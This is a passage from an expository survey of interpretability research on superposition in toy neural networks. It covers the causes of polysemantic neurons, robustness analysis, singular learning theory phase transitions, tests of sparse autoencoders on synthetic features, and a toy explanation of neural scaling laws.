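In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the number of neurons independently of the shortage of dimensions. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features into 64 numbers, so the features were already in superposition when the network received them. The network then had to recover the features using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which the researchers could make as large as they chose, for example 1,024 neurons, or two per feature.

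Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of pure neurons. The network trained at the highest rate had the most, with one pure neuron for each of 503 of its 512 features and two for each of another five. The loss therefore could not have determined how mixed the neurons were. That depended on which of several equally good solutions training reached.

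The pure neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until its feature gives it a strong input. So Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, where no neuron was active, and let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until learning began. The networks then became mostly pure even at low learning rates. About 65 mixed neurons remained, one more than the number of inputs, and they mainly made a linear correction to the output.

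Networks that started with negative biases matched the loss of the others with 16 to 128 neurons, did slightly worse with 256 to 512, and did better with more than 512. Larger layers had more pure neurons but needed more computation. When the network had to calculate absolute values instead, the solutions were no longer equally good, because purer networks had lower losses. A negative starting bias was not enough to produce these purer networks reliably.

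Jermyn and colleagues also looked for a sharp boundary but found none. They made the features more frequent until a typical input had more active features than the network had input dimensions. Mixed neurons gradually replaced pure ones, starting at about 16 active features per input, and almost no pure neurons remained at about 128.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found mixed neurons without any compression. Their network was similar to the original one, but had at least as many hidden dimensions as features and a penalty that favors few active neurons. The penalty pushes each feature toward a single neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly at the start. If two features start with the same strongest neuron and their weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference between them and training strengthens both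 weights.

In a network with n features and m neurons, two given features have a 1 in m chance of favoring the same neuron, and then a 1 in 2 chance of having opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up mixed by accident. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons out of 256 or 4 out of 4,096, and trained networks followed this trend. Adding neurons reduces the number of mixed ones, but far more slowly than it would if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

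The accidental pairs persisted partly because only one feature was active at a time in the training data. Two features on one neuron therefore never interfered with each other, and separating them would not have lowered the loss. If features were sometimes active together, sharing a neuron would raise the loss, and training might separate some of the pairs. Lecomte and colleagues present accident as an additional cause of polysemanticity that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons. Language models have at least one more cause. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do.

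Given these experiments, a mixed neuron isn't good evidence that a network is short of dimensions. The first toy network seemed to suggest otherwise, but it showed only that a shortage can produce mixed neurons.

### Agreement between differently built models

Comparing models in this way has a long history in population biology, where exact models are impractical and every usable one contains false assumptions. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*, and William Wimsatt described its purpose as separating the real from the illusory.

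*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates the method with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators depends on how fast the prey multiply, and the average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die. A pesticide that harms both slows the growth of the prey and speeds up the deaths of the predators, so the prey become more numerous relative to the predators. Both populations also rise and fall forever in this model. Adding a limit on how many prey the environment can support ends these cycles, but the effect of the pesticide remains, as it does when the model limits how much each predator can eat.

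Weisberg breaks the method into four steps. A researcher finds a result that several models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, interprets both as claims about the world, and then checks what would break the connection. The researcher can then conclude that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will show this result.

For the toy networks, such a statement might be that a network will store some features in full, make others share dimensions and ignore the rest if it has fewer dimensions than useful features, its loss penalizes both neglect and interference, and the features are sparse enough that neglect adds more to the loss than interference does. The budget argument supplies this common structure because it does not depend on squares or ReLUs. The plateau at ½ and the small blocks belong in a narrower statement about networks that filter out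 negative interference.

Levins also described how agreement between models can mislead. Two models of population growth agreed that species which multiply quickly have smaller average populations. But in both models, a higher growth rate also made oversized populations crash faster, which nobody had intended, and a small change to one model reversed the result. The toy networks also share assumptions, so they are only partly independent. In both main networks, the features are independent and equally sparse, and the loss is a squared error. Prieto and colleagues changed one of these assumptions by using correlated features, and found that interference could help the network instead of harming it.

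In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection. As Weisberg reconstructs it, a researcher may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees that the shared result is true only in the first case. In the other two it provides no evidence, because false models can all imply the same falsehood. Orzack and Sober doubted that the method was a sound way to confirm anything, since it involves only models and no data. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports that they also thought the idea was not properly defined.

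In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that he had never meant the method to replace observation, which guides the choice of the models' common core and later tests their predictions. Weisberg accepts that the objection is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but argues that a conditional statement can still gain support. An empirical study has to establish whether a real system has the structure described in that statement. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* lists several philosophers who deny that agreement among models confirms anything, and others who give it a limited or indirect role.

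The objection applies less strongly to toy networks than to models of foxes and hares. A trained toy is itself a neural network, so when two designs agree, researchers have observed the result in two real, though tiny, systems, which is ordinary evidence about small networks of this sort. To extend the conditional statement to a large network, researchers would have to check whether that network meets the conditions, including how many useful features it has and how heavy their tails are, because agreement among toys can't show this.

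## Replacing the sweep with mathematics

A sweep covers only the settings someone has tried and the solutions training happened to find. To get past these limits, some researchers have simplified the network or its data enough to prove results about the network.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the data so that each input activates exactly one of the n features, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Very sparse data approach this case if the empty inputs are left out. The features are equally important, and the network keeps its ReLU and biases.

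### A formula for the loss

With only one active feature, each output depends on a single overlap and a single bias. Suppose feature j is active at value v, and let a = Wᵢ·Wⱼ be its overlap with feature i. The output for feature i should be zero, but it is ReLU(av + bᵢ). If a is positive and bᵢ lies between −a and 0, the output stays at zero until v reaches −bᵢ/a and then rises in a straight line. The average squared error is

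∫ (av + bᵢ)² dv, from −bᵢ/a to 1, = (a + bᵢ)³ / 3a

Similar integrals cover the other cases. Adding them up gives the exact loss for any W and b, without any training.

For m = 2, Chen and colleagues used this formula to look for *critical points*, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. A critical point can be a minimum or a saddle. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near either kind because the slope drives the weight updates.

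They proved that regular polygons with 4 to 8 corners are critical points. For polygons with more than four corners, the proof reduces to two polynomial equations for the shared length and bias, which they solved by computer. In the pentagon, each vector has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. Because neighboring vectors overlap, a feature at full strength would produce a false signal of 0.42 in each neighbor, but the bias reduces this to 0.14. The total error on the five features is about a quarter of what it would be with vectors of length 1 and no bias.

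They also proved that if such a polygon is a critical point when every feature has a corner, it remains one when any number of features are added, as long as the network ignores the extra ones. For polygons with more than eight corners, they only conjecture that the polygon is a critical point if and only if the number of corners is a multiple of four. Their evidence is itself a sweep over the number of corners. They checked the numbers up to 203 that are not multiples of four and found no solution, and they plotted the equations for the first 50 multiples of four, starting at 8, and found a solution each time.

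The formula also shows that storing more features doesn't always lower the loss, even when the data is as sparse as possible. With eight features, the values in the paper give a loss of 0.1155 for the octagon and 0.1145 for a heptagon that ignores one feature. The octagon is so crowded that it needs a bias of −1.29 to suppress interference, and that bias also erases any feature whose value is below about 0.54.

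### Why a learner might prefer the worse polygon

Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights, while a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts from a *prior* distribution and updates it using the T training examples to get the *posterior*. Weights that fit the examples better gain probability. But a polygon's probability is the total over all the weights near it, so a polygon with a higher loss can be more probable if many nearby weights fit almost as well.

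Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures this room for variation by the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss less than ε above the solution's own occupy a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. A high λ means the weights have to be set precisely, so the theory uses λ as a measure of complexity. *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss the posterior favors.

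For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights and biases changes the loss. A network with six features and two dimensions has 12 weights and 6 biases, which gives 18 directions. The hexagon can only rotate as a whole without changing the loss, so 17 directions remain and λ is 8.5. The pentagon can also rotate, and the two weights and the bias of its ignored feature can vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7.

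| Arrangement of six features | Loss L | Complexity λ | Prior term c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with an output of zero for the sixth feature | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon, with a constant output of 1/12 for the sixth feature | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The constant 1/12 is the sixth feature's average value, since the feature is active in one input out of six and averages ½ when active. Using this constant lowers the loss but fixes the bias at 1/12 and the feature's vector at zero, so λ rises to the hexagon's value.

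The posterior favors the arrangement with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

T·L + λ log T + c

The loss is weighted by the number of examples, T, and the complexity only by log T. The simpler pentagon can therefore be more probable than the hexagon when there are few examples, but the more accurate hexagon becomes more probable once there are enough.

Loss and complexity alone put the switch where 0.02055T = 1.5 log T, at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues got a higher figure because they included the prior. Theirs is a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias, which favors small values, and the hexagon needs longer vectors and larger biases than the pentagon. The prior term is half the sum of their squares. It is 2.7535 higher for the hexagon, so the condition becomes

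0.02055T = 1.5 log T + 2.7535

The solution is T = 601, but this figure is less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms in the free energy are poorly understood, and they assume that the prior contributes most.

To test the prediction, they drew samples from the posterior at many values of T, using ten datasets for each, and sorted the sampled networks by their number of corners. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. With five features, the pentagon replaced the square, also as predicted. The method works best with an intermediate number of examples. Below about 400, many samples were too far from any known polygon to classify reliably, and at 4,000 most sampling runs stayed close to their starting points.

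The close match with 601 may be partly luck. The paper's probability model halves the squared error, but the calculation of 601 leaves out the factor of ½. Including it would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 examples. The paper describes the sampler as using the halved version, so either the code also left out the factor or the neglected constants happened to offset the difference. The samples still show a switch from the simpler polygon to the more accurate one.

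### Training gets stuck at the pentagon

Chen and colleagues then trained networks in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples, starting from slightly perturbed squares. In the runs with a transition, the loss stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly and leveled off again. On each plateau, the weights matched one of the critical points they had classified. Some runs moved between variants of the square, in which one or more corners may be inactive, and others went on to the pentagon. Each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples at T = 100, also paused at known critical points, and those with lower loss had higher complexity.

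No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon clearly has the higher posterior probability at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues say the switch may be very improbable at any one step, but their formula suggests a stronger explanation. If the sixth feature has a very short vector and a clearly negative bias, its output is zero for every input, and when the feature is active, its signal is too weak to overcome the negative biases of the other five. Small changes to its vector or bias then affect no output, so their gradient is zero on every training example. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this problem, because it compares the two regions without moving between them.

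Chen and colleagues propose the reverse dependence. Under their *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, whenever training switches from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the switches they saw in training, and were inconclusive for those two.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't predict when a training run will switch. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts the waiting time before a switch. In 60 toy superposition networks, the direction of the relationship depended on how the switches were detected, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

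Researchers use the word "phase" for all of these, and the same network can be in different phases depending on which meaning they use.

| What "phase" refers to | What changes it | Result for six features, one active at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The solution with the lowest loss | A setting such as sparsity or importance | Hexagon, among the known solutions |
| The region with most of the posterior probability | The number of examples, T | Pentagon, then hexagon from about 600 to 700 examples |
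| A solution at which training pauses | Training time | Variants of the square, then the pentagon |

At 500 examples, the hexagon has the lowest loss but the posterior favors the pentagon. At 1,000 examples, the posterior favors the hexagon too, but a training run can still end at the pentagon. A phase diagram is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it shows the solution with the lowest loss, the one the posterior favors, or the one training reaches.

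### When more than one feature is active

The formula holds only if exactly one feature is active. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis explored what happens as the data become less sparse. They trained 4,000 networks with six features and two dimensions at ten levels of sparsity, starting half from a hexagon and half from a disturbed square. Each feature was either on or off, and every input had at least one feature on.

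The hexagon had the lowest loss at sparsities of 0.964 and above. At 0.938 the best solution was a slightly irregular pentagon, at 0.811 it was one of several squares, and at 0.671 triangles and squares did about equally well. If one feature is always on and each of the other five is on with probability 1 − S, about 17 percent of inputs have more than one active feature at S = 0.964, and about 27 percent do at S = 0.938. So the hexagon, which is the best shape when only one feature is active, remains the best until the share of inputs with more than one active feature reaches somewhere between those two percentages.

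Networks that started from squares seldom reached the hexagon, even where it was the best solution. In many of them, some features got stuck with a short vector and a large negative bias, as in the pentagon. A few extra runs suggested that networks would have reached the hexagon more often with larger training steps.

Their hexagon also differs from the one in the table above. Its vectors have length √2 and its biases are −1. Neighboring features overlap by exactly 1, which the bias cancels, and a feature that is on produces an output of 2 − 1 = 1. The loss is therefore zero when features are either on or off and only one is on at a time. A footnote to the post quotes Zhongtian Chen's explanation that his paper did not classify this solution because it lies on a boundary where the loss formula isn't smooth. The kind of data matters more here, because if the features take uniform values, these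 weights turn a value v into ReLU(2v − 1). The loss is then 1/12, or 0.083, which is higher than the pentagon's, so the omission does not affect the comparison between the pentagon and the hexagon.

### Limits on every possible solution

A list of critical points can miss a better solution, as the shortlist of candidates did for the two-feature map. A bound on the loss avoids this problem because it holds for every W. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved such bounds for a variant of the toy network in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. Their network has no biases, and it raises each signal to an odd power q, such as 3, instead of applying a ReLU. The values of active features are distributed symmetrically around zero, and all features are equally important.

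They asked how far the network can reduce the loss below that of a network that always outputs zeros. If the features' directions are at right angles, the largest possible reduction is proportional to pm, because the network stores m features and each is active with probability p. The same limit holds for a linear network (q = 1), whatever its directions. With a higher power and superposition, the largest reduction R satisfies

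C₁ · min(pm^q, mp^(1/q)) ≤ R ≤ C₂ · pm^q

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on q and the distribution of feature values. The result requires m to be large enough and n to be greater than m^q. When p is at most 1/m^q, the two sides differ only by a constant, so the bounds show how R grows. If q = 3 and m = 10, p must be at most 0.001, and R then grows as if the network stored about 1,000 features instead of 10. The constants are unknown, so 1,000 is only a rough scale.

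The upper bound comes from counting. The cube of a weighted sum of m hidden values is a weighted sum of m³ products, each of three hidden values. The best linear readout of these products can lower the loss by only about p per product.

For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner constructed m^q directions whose overlaps are all at most about 1/√m. Raising a weak signal to the power q makes it much weaker. For example, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed. The squared error from one overlap is then about 1/m^q, so the total error from m^q overlaps is roughly constant for each active feature, and storing the features is still worthwhile. Unlike a ReLU, an odd power weakens small interference of either sign.

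The gap between the upper and lower bounds widens for denser features. If feature values follow a normal or similarly concentrated distribution, R also can't exceed a constant times m, whatever the activation function. Numerical experiments with cubes and 10 or 15 dimensions agreed with the predicted growth at low densities but did not show which bound is closer at higher densities.

The construction uses advanced results about finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured. They leave as an open problem which solutions training reaches. Their lower bound therefore shows what some set of weights can achieve, while the upper bound also applies to trained networks.

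### What a proof adds to a sweep

A sweep could have suggested that the reduction in loss grows with the cube of m. The proof also explains that the exponent is three because each product multiplies three hidden values together. It holds for every W and every sufficiently large m, including solutions nobody has thought of and sizes too large to train. The theorem about ignored features likewise holds for any number of extra features, whereas a sweep can test only finitely many.

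An approximate derivation can also provide an explanation, but a sweep then has to show that the approximation is good enough. Guo and colleagues treated the interference in a large toy network as random noise. If a network ignores a feature, the resulting error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, m, whereas the interference from storing the feature falls as m grows. Setting the two equal gives the value of m at which the network begins to store every feature. This value grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. In their sweeps, the transitions at different values of E lined up when they rescaled m by this formula.

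A proof usually requires a simpler network. Chen and colleagues had to exclude inputs with two active features, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner dropped the ReLU and the bias. A theorem doesn't show how much its conclusion changes when an assumption is slightly false, so Neubauer and Assis had to train networks to find out how far an assumption can fail before the hexagon stops being the best solution.

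A proof about a toy network can't show that a language model meets the proof's assumptions, and neither can agreement between differently built toys. Researchers can still estimate λ in networks that have no exact formula for the loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) did so for systems that learn from rewards. Their regret, which is how far they fall short of the best possible reward, dropped rapidly as the estimated λ rose. This resembles what happens in the toy network, but the evidence comes from measuring those systems, not from the theorems about polygons.

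## Toy networks as a test bed for tools that search for features

Researchers need tools to estimate λ in networks with no exact formula for it, and to find features that nobody has listed. Toy networks are useful for testing these tools because their features are known.

The main tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to split another network's activity into many rarely active directions. It takes a hidden vector h, computes a longer list of numbers z = ReLU(Vh + c), and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions called *atoms*, each scaled by one entry of z. Its loss is the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z, which keeps most entries at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. If h is a sum of a few feature directions, each atom should ideally settle on one of them. In a toy network,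 researchers can check this by computing the cosine between an atom and a feature's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### The first trial

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test in 2022, described in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated hidden activity directly, without a toy network, by adding up about five of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Over almost a tenfold range of penalties, the atoms closely matched the true directions. Dictionaries (sets of atoms) up to eight times larger than necessary also recovered nearly all of them. This slightly surprised the team, because an autoencoder could have rebuilt the activity well from the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak.

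The team looked for signs of good settings that could be used on real networks, where the true features are not known. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since correct dictionaries would contain the same features, while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. Another was the presence of atoms that never activated, which in the toy data meant that the dictionary was large enough.

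The signs looked quite different in a small language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned different atoms, and even the largest had no unused ones. The team listed possible reasons, including dictionaries that were still too small, noisy data and a lack of consistent features. One team member later commented that they strongly suspected too little training was the cause, and that they regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features. By then, two groups had used the method on language models.

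### Counting features in 100 toy networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a layer contains. They add up each atom's activation over many inputs and calculate its share pᵢ of the total. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 if four atoms have equal shares, and about 1.2 if one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Dividing F by the number of hidden dimensions, m, gives the effective features per dimension, and a value above 1 counts as superposition.

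To check the measure, they trained 100 toy networks with the same 20 features, five hidden neurons and importances as in the first sweep by Elhage and colleagues. They varied the sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999 so that the networks would have different, known amounts of superposition. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 atoms on 10,000 hidden vectors from each network.

The paper reports two correlations between the measure and reference values that Bereska and colleagues took from the toy networks' weights. The correlation was 0.99 when they calculated the measure from those same weights, which shows that the formula tracks the overlaps visible in WᵀW but involves no autoencoder. It was 0.94 when they used the autoencoders' activations instead, as they would have to in a real network.

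The test also ruled out an alternative, ‖W‖²/m, which is the inverse of the dimensions per feature that Elhage and colleagues plotted. It also reached 0.99 on the toy weights, but on the autoencoders' weights it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

Even a correlation of 0.94 leaves room for error. It would be just as high if every count were twice too large, and it is easier to achieve across networks that range from almost no superposition to a great deal than across similar ones. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analyzed with the same settings. They also describe when it fails:

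| Condition | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong penalty | Features disappear from the count | Experiment |
| Very weak penalty | One feature splits into several atoms, and the count grows with the dictionary | Experiment |
| Dictionary too small for the features | Correlation falls | Experiment |
| Very large dictionary | Features split and correlation falls | Experiment |
| Toy network too small or too large to train reliably | Correlation falls | Experiment |
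| Poor reconstruction, or atoms that correspond to nothing | Count too low or too high | Argument |
| Features that are correlated, hierarchical or not single directions | Count no longer matches the number of separate features | Argument |
| Inputs unlike those the network normally handles | Biased count | Argument |

They attribute the failures in their experiments to the toy networks or to the training of the autoencoders, not to the measure. But in a real network the measure depends on an autoencoder, so a badly trained autoencoder gives a wrong count even if the measure itself is sound.

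They had hoped to repeat the validation on small transformers with known algorithms for sorting and reversing lists. When they compressed these networks into fewer dimensions, accuracy collapsed before any superposition appeared, probably because the features were not sparse. The second test therefore covered only the low end of the scale.

### Matching a feature and responding to it

A count of features can be right even if the atoms point in the wrong directions. Bal checked the directions and whether each atom responds to the feature it matches. Bal's map of toy networks showed no dedicated features when S was at least 0.8 and there were at least twice as many features as dimensions. The network for the autoencoder tests was in this range, with 32 features, eight dimensions, S = 0.95 and importances of 0.9ⁱ. It stored 22 of the features and dropped the rest.

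Bal trained autoencoders with 128 atoms on this network and counted a stored feature as recovered if its cosine with some atom was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign.

| Autoencoder | Active atoms per input | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| Four largest entries kept | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| Thirteen largest entries kept | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

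The autoencoder with by far the lowest error recovered the fewest features. The penalty also makes an autoencoder's outputs too small, as a comment under the Conjecture report illustrates. If an autoencoder must reproduce the number 2 and its loss is (2 − x)² + x, the best output is 1.5. Bal measured this effect by keeping the same atoms active and adjusting only their strengths to minimize the error. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average in the autoencoder with a penalty and stayed the same in the one that kept four entries.

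Bal tested for causal effect by presenting one feature at a time, setting the activation of its matching atom to zero and running the result through the toy network's output stage. In the autoencoder that kept four entries, this typically changed the feature's own output about 134 times as much as the other outputs on average. But two of the 22 matching atoms never responded to their feature in 500 inputs, although their absolute cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

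This happened because features 1 and 8 were an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions, and one atom lay along their shared axis. The score ignored the sign, so the atom counted as the match for both features. But its activation can't be negative, so it responded only to feature 1. Forcing the activation to a negative value did raise the output for feature 8, so someone could use the atom to add feature 8 but not to detect it. The other unresponsive atom had the same problem.

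Bal concludes that better training can't remove this failure. But a rough calculation suggests that the autoencoder had not lost the two features. Each is active in 5 percent of inputs, and its squared value averages ⅓ when active. If their directions have length 1, failing to reconstruct both would add about 0.033 to the error, three times the total error in the table. Other atoms must therefore have represented them, and a search that accounted for sign might have found atoms that respond to them. If so, the flaw lies mainly in the rule for matching atoms to features.

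The abstract reports a much worse result for the autoencoder that kept 13 entries, with unresponsive atoms for up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. That figure comes from 17 of the 22 best matches, but the text names only one of the 17 as having passed. In a rerun with stricter control of the software, 18 features passed and three of them had unresponsive atoms. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new software settings. But the original runs had recovered only 11 percent of features, with little variation between them, so a jump to 18 out of 22 makes both rates doubtful.

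### A sweep over the instrument's own settings

Researchers can also hold the features fixed and sweep the settings of the autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 correlated features at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions, about 11 of them active at a time. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active atoms learned every feature exactly. With an average of 18, some atoms mixed several features, and with an average of five, every atom did.

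Training favored the wrong atoms when too few atoms could be active at once. With five active atoms, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. A few atoms can account for more of the activity if they mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, below the right number of active atoms, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error.

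A larger sweep, reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), found no setting in which the autoencoders recovered the features. The data had 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average. In some datasets, pairs of features were nested, so that one could be active only when the other was. The sweep was designed to map where autoencoders recover the features and where they merge nested ones into a single atom.

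In 200 training runs at ten combinations of settings, Plascencia found no run that recovered all the features and none that merged a pair. Only 215 of 51,200 possible one-to-one matches between features and atoms reached a cosine of 0.95. The typical best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, whereas random atoms would score about 0.35. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of atoms that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active. Doubling the training time at one combination changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method covered all 165 combinations and again produced no full recoveries or merges.

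The result is hard to square with the earlier successes until one compares the data.

| Test | Features and dimensions | Features active on average | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 in 256 | About 5 | Nearly all recovered |
| Bal | 22 stored in 8 | About 1 | All recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 50 in 100 | 11 | All recovered |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | Up to 8 | Under 5% recovered |

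Plascencia suggests that the data were more crowded, the autoencoder lacked later improvements and the criteria were stricter. The effect of crowding can be estimated from the overlap between random directions, which is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. If k features of equal strength are active, they produce a false signal of about √(k/d) along the direction of an inactive feature, compared with a signal of about 1 for an active one. The false signal is typically 0.14 in the Conjecture data and 0.35 in Plascencia's. An autoencoder that already had the true directions and treated any signal above 0.5 as an active feature would produce about 20 false positives per input in Plascencia's data and fewer than one per ten inputs in Conjecture's.

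But crowding can't explain every failure. According to *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, autoencoders learned atoms for combinations of features, and this largely persisted even when 75 percent of the inputs contained only one feature.

### Known signals and unknown ones

Testing an instrument on a known signal is called *calibration*. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, describes it as the use of a surrogate signal to standardize an instrument. For example, if a spectrometer reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen, physicists have reason to trust its reading of an unknown gas.

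In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins questioned how much calibration can settle. He had studied the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, and to find that out they needed a working detector. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

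Physicists calibrated the bars with electrostatic pulses. Collins argues that this need not have ended the regress, because one could dispute whether such a pulse affects a bar the way a gravitational wave does. Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the calibration. Franklin criticized this account in 1994, and Collins replied that he had never argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

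The objection is serious for sparse autoencoders. All the tests in the table used sums of feature directions, yet recovery ranged from complete to almost none. A good score on one invented dataset therefore can't show that an autoencoder works on another, let alone on a trained network.

But if a critic says that the known signal differs from the unknown one in some respect, researchers using toy networks can often change that respect and repeat the test, an option that was not available in the dispute over Weber's bars. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like that of "dog" and "animal". They tested five kinds of autoencoder, and none was perfect. The tests also reproduced patterns known from language models, such as a kind of autoencoder that reconstructs poorly but has unusually good atoms.

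Researchers can also test a rule learned from toy networks on a real one. In the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, atoms overlapped least when the number of active atoms was right. In two language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that overlap rose sharply when too few atoms were active. The autoencoders were best at recognizing labeled concepts just before that rise. The point of lowest overlap was a less reliable guide because one of the overlap curves had a long, nearly flat bottom.

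Toy data must be easier than a language model's in every way that matters before an autoencoder's failure on them implies failure in the language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on this assumption when they call their benchmark a lower-bound test, reasoning that an autoencoder that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work in a language model. Plascencia's data may be more crowded than a real layer, so failure there doesn't imply failure in a language model. That failure is still a counterexample to the general assumption that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error must have found the true features.

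The objection is strongest where all the surrogates share an assumption. Each dataset contains definite feature directions, so changing their number, frequency or correlations cannot test whether a trained network has such directions at all. Testing an autoencoder on an untrained network is a useful check here. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers, so a good score alone is not evidence that the atoms reflect anything the network learned. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose taking the known signal from the real network. For a specific task, they compare the autoencoder's atoms with directions calculated from labeled concepts. This avoids invented data, but it can test only for concepts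 that a researcher has thought to label.

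## Carrying a toy result over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a rule about autoencoders using synthetic data, then applied it to two language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, carried over a result about the toy network itself. They wanted to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. The improvement follows a *neural scaling law*, meaning that the loss, apart from a part that no model can remove, falls as a power of the model's size. Each doubling in size therefore removes about the same fraction of the remaining removable loss. A toy sweep suggested a reason for this, and they then looked for signs of it in real models.

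### Weight decay as a dial

A language model's size depends partly on its width, the number of dimensions in its hidden vectors, which corresponds to m in the toy network. Sweeping m shows how the toy's loss depends on width, but this relationship may vary with how many features the network stores. In the earlier sweeps, that number changed with the sparsity of the data. Liu, Liu and Gore used weight decay to control it without changing the data.

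A feature's direction keeps its length only if training lengthens it as fast as weight decay shortens it. Rare features appear in few inputs, so training does little to lengthen their directions. Strong decay leaves the network with only its most frequent features. A negative decay rate makes the weights grow, and the network then stores even the rarest features. Liu, Liu and Gore call these two outcomes weak and strong superposition. In both regimes, they varied m and how quickly the frequencies fall from the most common feature to the rarest.

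### Missing features and crowded features

Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features that the network ignores. Number the features from the most to the least frequent, and let pᵢ be the density of feature i. If the network stores the first m, its loss is roughly proportional to the total density of the rest:

Σᵢ pᵢ, for i > m

The loss is a power law of width only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss shrinks roughly like 1/m^(a − 1), so doubling the width m removes 29 percent of the loss when a = 1.5 and half of it when a = 2. If the frequencies fall exponentially, so does the loss, and if all features are equally frequent, the loss falls linearly with width.

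Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the condition for this scaling as sufficiently balanced frequencies.

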